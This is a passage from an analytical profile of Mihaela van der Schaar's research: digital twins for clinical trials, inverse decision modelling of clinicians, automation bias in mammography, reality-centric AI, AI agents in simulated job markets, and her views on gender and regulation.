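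All such methods work only if the records include whatever guided the doctor's choice. If doctors in the invented example had judged severity by a patient's appearance and never written it down, no calculation could separate the rows of the table. The methods also need to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, which is impossible for severe cases if doctors treat all of them.

### Digital twins and clinical trials

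Randomised trials avoid the problem by assigning treatment at random, but they are slow and expensive. In *Causal inference and digital twins*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Peck and colleagues (2026) note that late-stage trials often cost more than $500 million, typically exclude over 75% of patients and can lose up to 30% of participants before the end. Van der Schaar, the paper's senior author, has made trials the focus of her current programme. She wants to use treatment-effect methods to find the patients most likely to benefit, and digital twins (computer models of particular patients) to simulate how each patient would respond to different treatments.

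Van der Schaar first set out the plan in a 2025 manifesto, *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials*, written with Peck and other colleagues. They proposed using simulated patients, or twins, to fill part of a trial's control group, so that more of the real participants could receive the new drug. A twin could also replace a participant who dropped out. Regulators usually ask for two large trials before approving a drug, and van der Schaar and her colleagues suggested that the second might be unnecessary if twins could predict a whole trial's result.

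The 2026 paper, a peer-reviewed roadmap in *npj Digital Medicine*, is more careful. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues think twins are best used for now in designing trials and in early, exploratory studies. In the trials that decide approval, they would limit twins to narrow roles fixed in advance, and they leave out the idea of dropping the second trial. They still suggest that twins could continue the records of people who drop out "without imputation or data loss". The claim about imputation is hard to accept, since filling a gap with a model's output is imputation.

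Their strongest evidence from van der Schaar's own group is a test of SyncTwin, which used British health records to estimate how far statins lower LDL cholesterol. The result closely matched that of the Heart Protection Study, a large randomised trial. This is a good check on the method but an easy one, because the true answer was already known and cholesterol responds quickly and is measured in a routine blood test. Deaths and heart attacks, which mattered most in the trial, are harder to estimate from records.

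Regulators have gone furthest in accepting a more modest technique from outside her group. The European Medicines Agency has issued a favourable opinion on PROCOVA, in which a model trained on past trials predicts how each participant would do without the new drug. Statisticians use these predictions to remove some of the variation between patients, who are still assigned to treatments at random. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, adjusting for them removes 0.5² = 25% of the variance, and the trial needs about a quarter fewer people.

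Eight of the roadmap's 19 authors work for drug companies: three for Sanofi, two for GSK, and one each for AstraZeneca, EMD Serono and Takeda. Three more work for the consultancies Accenture and QuantumBlack. One GSK author is Tony Wood, the company's chief scientific officer, according to the van der Schaar Lab's *New paper sets out a roadmap for the future of clinical trials*. AstraZeneca and GSK also fund CCAIM. These authors know how trials run and where they fail, which is useful in such a plan. Their employers would also gain from smaller control groups and faster approvals, so the roadmap's optimistic claims about savings need support from people with less at stake.

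Outside researchers are more cautious. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review from August 2026, most digital twins in healthcare are still conceptual or at an early stage, and researchers should compare them with ordinary decision-making on new patients. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support*, from the same month, adds that a twin must separate what doctors can change, such as a dose, from what they cannot, such as age. Otherwise it may treat a correlation as the effect of a treatment. Van der Schaar makes a similar argument for basing twins on causes, and her lab describes the remaining challenge as turning its methods into validated tools for real trials.

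Van der Schaar's next proposal, in the white paper *Clinical Trials as Continuously Learning Systems*, is more ambitious. A group of AI agents would examine a planned trial from different angles, including biology, statistics, regulation and competition from other drugs. They would test their disagreements on shared digital twins and look for weak assumptions before a company committed money and patients to the trial.

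A consortium called ClinSilico may build some of this. Cambridge University Health Partners, an alliance of local universities and hospitals, is forming it with CCAIM and others. Van der Schaar's team will lead the technical work, according to the alliance's *Introducing ClinSilico*. Members would share data from their past trials to train digital twins, recruitment tools and AI agents. The partners were still inviting companies to join in September 2026.

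## Learning from human decisions, and her public views on AI

Van der Schaar's digital twins are meant to give doctors better information about their patients. Around 2020, her group also began to study the doctors themselves. She calls this work quantitative epistemology, and in her slides for a workshop keynote, *Quantitative Epistemology* (van der Schaar, 2021), she explains the name as the study of knowledge through things that can be measured. In her abstract for a talk that December (van der Schaar Lab, *BNA Symposium on AI*, 2021), she says the group wants to model how people gather information, form beliefs and act on them. It hopes to find weaknesses such as cognitive biases, selective attention and poor memory of past cases, and help people decide better. In the keynote, she contrasted this with what she called the standard agenda of machine learning, which studies human decisions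 to replace and outperform the people who make them.

### Working out a doctor's goals

The work builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals, expressed as rewards, that would explain someone's observed decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward for each outcome and looks for the behaviour that earns the most.

Suppose a doctor orders a test whenever a patient's risk of a disease exceeds 20%, and the test never misses the disease. Let the harm of ordering the test be 1 and the harm of missing a case be *C*. At a risk of exactly 20%, the doctor has no preference between testing and not testing, so the expected harm of not testing, 0.20 × *C*, must equal the harm of testing, 1. This gives *C* = 5, so the doctor acts as if missing a case were five times as bad as ordering a test.

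That answer depends on the doctor judging the risk correctly. If the doctor wrongly believes that these patients have a 40% risk, the equation becomes 0.40 × *C* = 1, and the implied cost of a missed case is only 2.5. The hospital's records would look the same either way. If the hospital thought its doctors ordered too many tests, it would need to know which explanation was right, because showing doctors the true disease rates helps only if they have misjudged the risk.

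### Inverse decision modelling

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, first presented in 2021, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) proposed a general framework for this kind of problem. The analyst fixes some of the quantities that could explain a decision, as a standard of good practice, and the software estimates the others from the records. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimates the rewards, but in their main application the three researchers fix the rewards and estimate how far the doctor falls short of pursuing them perfectly.

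They assume that a doctor chooses as if maximising

reward − *α* × (departure from habit) − *β* × (departure from an unbiased view) − *η* × (departure from a default belief).

The departures are differences between probability distributions, and the three weights set how strongly each departure counts against a choice. The inverses of the weights represent three traits. Flexibility is 1/*α*, and a doctor with little of it sticks to routine whatever the case. Optimism is 1/*β*, the extent to which hopes for a good outcome influence the doctor's expectations. Adaptivity is 1/*η*, and a doctor who lacks it barely changes their mind when new results come in.

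The first test of the method used simulated doctors, who could keep monitoring a patient or declare the disease present or absent. A correct diagnosis earned a reward of 10, a wrong one carried a penalty of 36, and each round of monitoring carried a penalty of 1. A diagnosis therefore broke even when the doctor was 36/46, or 78%, sure of it. One simulated doctor was too optimistic and another adapted too little. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at about 26 for one and 27 for the other, each with a margin of 3. It therefore made both doctors look less worried about mistakes than they were, and it could not tell them apart. The new method could distinguish them when the rewards were fixed at their true values.

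However, the framework requires someone to know the true rewards. If an analyst sets the penalty for a missed case at 5, a doctor who tests patients above 20% risk looks accurate. If the analyst sets it at 2.5, the same doctor seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. The framework usefully makes this assumption explicit, so other people can dispute it, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Researchers know the rewards in a simulation because they chose them, but doctors and patients may disagree about how bad a missed case is.

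Jarrett and colleagues also used records of 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research study, to examine when doctors order an MRI scan. Scans are informative but expensive. Van der Schaar gave the estimates of *β* in her keynote, and the last column follows from them.

| Patients | *β* | Optimism (1/*β*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 0.26 |
| With ApoE4, a genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 0.0017 |
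| Women | 920.70 | 0.0011 |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.0004 |

The figures do not support her conclusion that clinicians are "overly pessimistic" about patients at risk. A very large *β* keeps a doctor's expectations close to the unbiased view, so an optimism score near zero means the doctor is neutral. If anything, the doctors were too optimistic about patients in general and roughly accurate about the higher-risk groups. Another problem is that the study's protocol sets a schedule for scanning volunteers, so some of what looks like a doctor's choice may just follow that schedule.

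*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a paper on learning from imperfect demonstrations, points out that a clinician's intent shifts as the patient's condition progresses. A doctor may aim for a cure at first and for comfort later, and a single set of rewards fitted to the whole record might describe neither stage. Van der Schaar's group had already worked on a version of this problem, and her 2021 list of methods included one that allows a decision-maker's beliefs about the rewards to change over time.

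### Empowering doctors

Van der Schaar ended the 2021 keynote by calling for machines that work with people "to empower them, not to replace them". In the partnership she described, software analyzes a doctor's decisions, points out useful information and warns of possible biases. The doctor corrects the software in turn, and both improve. Her lab has since published an essay titled *The case for Human AI Empowerment*.

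Doctors can correct a model's advice only if they can see what it is based on. In her 2020 interview with Omaar, van der Schaar said that clinicians, researchers and patients each need a different kind of explanation. She described INVASE, a program from her group that examines another model's predictions. One part picks out the facts about a patient that seem to matter, such as age or blood pressure, and another checks how well those facts account for the original prediction. These facts can differ from patient to patient. She also said that her group could turn opaque models into equations of similar accuracy, so doctors no longer had to choose between accuracy and transparency.

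Some of her own work shows how hard it is to separate helping doctors from replacing them. MAMMO, a system she developed with Kyono for reading mammograms, can either read the images alongside a radiologist or sort them and pass on only those that need a radiologist. Sorting saves radiologists time because the software replaces them for the remaining images. The lab seems to have recognised this early on, since it titled another of its essays *Automated machine learning will empower some and replace others*.

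A more serious objection is that doctors may defer to the software instead of using their own judgement, in which case they add little as second readers. Dratsch and colleagues tested for this deference in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the accuracy of the very experienced fell from 82% to below 50%.

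This makes the lab's own language look careless. In the van der Schaar Lab's *Forging Human-Machine Partnerships*, Andreas Bedorf writes that machines must become "fully trusted co-workers" of clinicians. Full trust is the wrong aim for a tool that sometimes makes mistakes. Van der Schaar could fairly reply that her methods are designed to detect biases and that excessive trust in software is one, but clinicians would then be relying on more software to warn them.

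Another objection is economic. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) uses trends in patents for workplace technology to argue that AI design still centres on automating tasks, despite decades of research on designing technology around people. Good design by van der Schaar's lab would not prevent a hospital that buys software to support its radiologists from later employing fewer of them.

### Reality-centric AI, agents and jobs

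Around 2022, van der Schaar and Andrew Rashbass, a former chief executive of The Economist Group, set out a broader programme in the van der Schaar Lab's *The case for Reality-centric AI*. They divide the field into two kinds of work. "Petri-dish AI" tackles problems that are hard to solve but easy to state, such as games. "Reality-centric AI" starts from the real world, where data are incomplete, people want different things and the rules change. They think Petri-dish AI gets too much of the investment.

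Their eight aims include models that choose a suitable way to represent a problem, work with messy data and keep adapting after deployment. They also want models to weigh the cost of extra data against its value. For example, a model should not request another blood test that costs £50 if the resulting improvement in decisions is worth an average of £30 per patient.

Much of this is sensible, and it describes medicine well. But the claim that current models "cannot operate" in the real world, or are fatally brittle there, goes too far. Van der Schaar's own group had reported using CPAS, its COVID-19 forecasting system, in British hospitals in 2020. The essay also argues that adding real-world complexity to models built for simple domains would be much harder than starting with it. Large language models don't fit neatly into either category. They began with the narrow task of predicting text,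 and her lab now builds many of its systems on them.

By September 2025 she was describing AI agents, systems that reason and take actions towards a goal, as the clearest embodiment of the reality-centric vision. In the van der Schaar Lab's *AI Agents*, she, Tennison Liu and Marika Niihori claim that the lab anticipated and shaped the rise of agents. The earlier essay predicted that AI agents would need common standards to work together. But researchers had studied software agents for decades, and van der Schaar told Omaar in 2020 that her own early work in America had been about agents competing for scarce resources.

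The post is most convincing about copilots, which help experts do work they could not do alone. One copilot, CliMB, uses conversation to guide a clinician through the whole process of building a prediction model, with no programming. It extends the idea behind AutoPrognosis but keeps the clinician involved at each step.

Her work on agents and jobs returns to the economics she studied at UCLA. Employers cannot be sure how good a worker is before hiring (adverse selection) or how hard the worker tries afterwards (moral hazard), so they rely on reputation. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) expect the same forces to affect AI agents, which will therefore need to judge their own abilities and reason about the others in the market.

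*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a later paper on the lab's list, examines this in AI-Work, a simulated market for short-term work. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains to become more competitive. Its performance changes its reputation, which affects the work it gets later. Suppose an agent earns 10 a round, and giving up one round to train would raise that to 12. It would recover the lost income after five more rounds, so training raises its total income only if the market lasts longer than that and rivals do not improve as quickly.

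These papers are about how agents succeed, not how people would fare alongside them. An agent that can detect its own limits would work better with a human worker, but it would also be better able to replace one.

### Rethinking the scientific method

When the Francis Crick Institute appointed her in June 2026, van der Schaar said in its announcement that AI should do more than assist scientists "at the margins". She said it should "help us rethink the scientific method" by combining human insight and machine intelligence in new ways. She also wants the hardest questions in biology and medicine to inspire new kinds of AI.

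The van der Schaar Lab's *From Phenomena to Problems* summarises a 2026 white paper on "open-beginningness", the ability to notice something nobody was looking for and judge whether it deserves investigation. Alexander Fleming did this in 1928, when he saw that bacteria had failed to grow near a mould on a contaminated dish. Most AI systems work on a problem that somebody has already defined. The lab distinguishes open-beginningness from anomaly detection, which looks for unusual values within a description of the world that someone has already supplied.

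It is a good account of something current systems may lack, but it will be hard to test. The lab acknowledges that when the system makes a judgement, there may be no correct answer to check it against. Researchers could test a system on past discoveries, but that would favour one that flagged everything. Suppose one odd observation in 1,000 leads somewhere. A system that caught it but also flagged 5% of the rest would give scientists about 50 false leads for each real one. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how much work it took to follow them up.

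### Women in engineering

In her 2020 essay on the gender imbalance in AI, van der Schaar argued that engineering's image as a macho world of machines puts women off. She described it instead as creative work that begins with human problems. She did not ask for strict parity and thought it acceptable for some professions to appeal more to one sex. She was concerned about wasted talent and, in medicine, the risk that systems designed without enough women would make existing biases worse.

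The argument about medicine is the stronger one, though adding women to a team would not by itself correct records that describe women's illnesses badly. She also wrote, citing only her own experience, that women are particularly valuable where research depends on communication between disciplines. She announced a programme of lectures and courses for women interested in the field, and her lab launched a series called WeCREATE on International Women's Day in 2022.

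### Regulation and risk

Van der Schaar has made recommendations to government on the governance of AI, according to a post from 18 September 2023 listed by the van der Schaar Lab.

In their essay, van der Schaar and Rashbass argue that AI models in fields such as medicine and finance should stay under human control and remain accountable to people. Regulation may require rigorous testing and human sign-off, and they say developers should state such constraints formally and monitor whether a model meets them. They also ask for estimates of uncertainty, guarantees of performance and "alignment with human goals". The essay is about models that do particular jobs and takes no position on whether general-purpose AI threatens human survival. Van der Schaar's medical research doesn't show her opinion on that either.

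The 2025 post on agents leaves the question of trust in high-stakes uses to future research. It describes a possible network of agents in which one might simulate a patient, another plan the treatment and a third turn the findings into new hypotheses, while a copilot keeps human experts in control. But the copilot is an AI agent too, and the post does not explain how the experts would know if it had failed.
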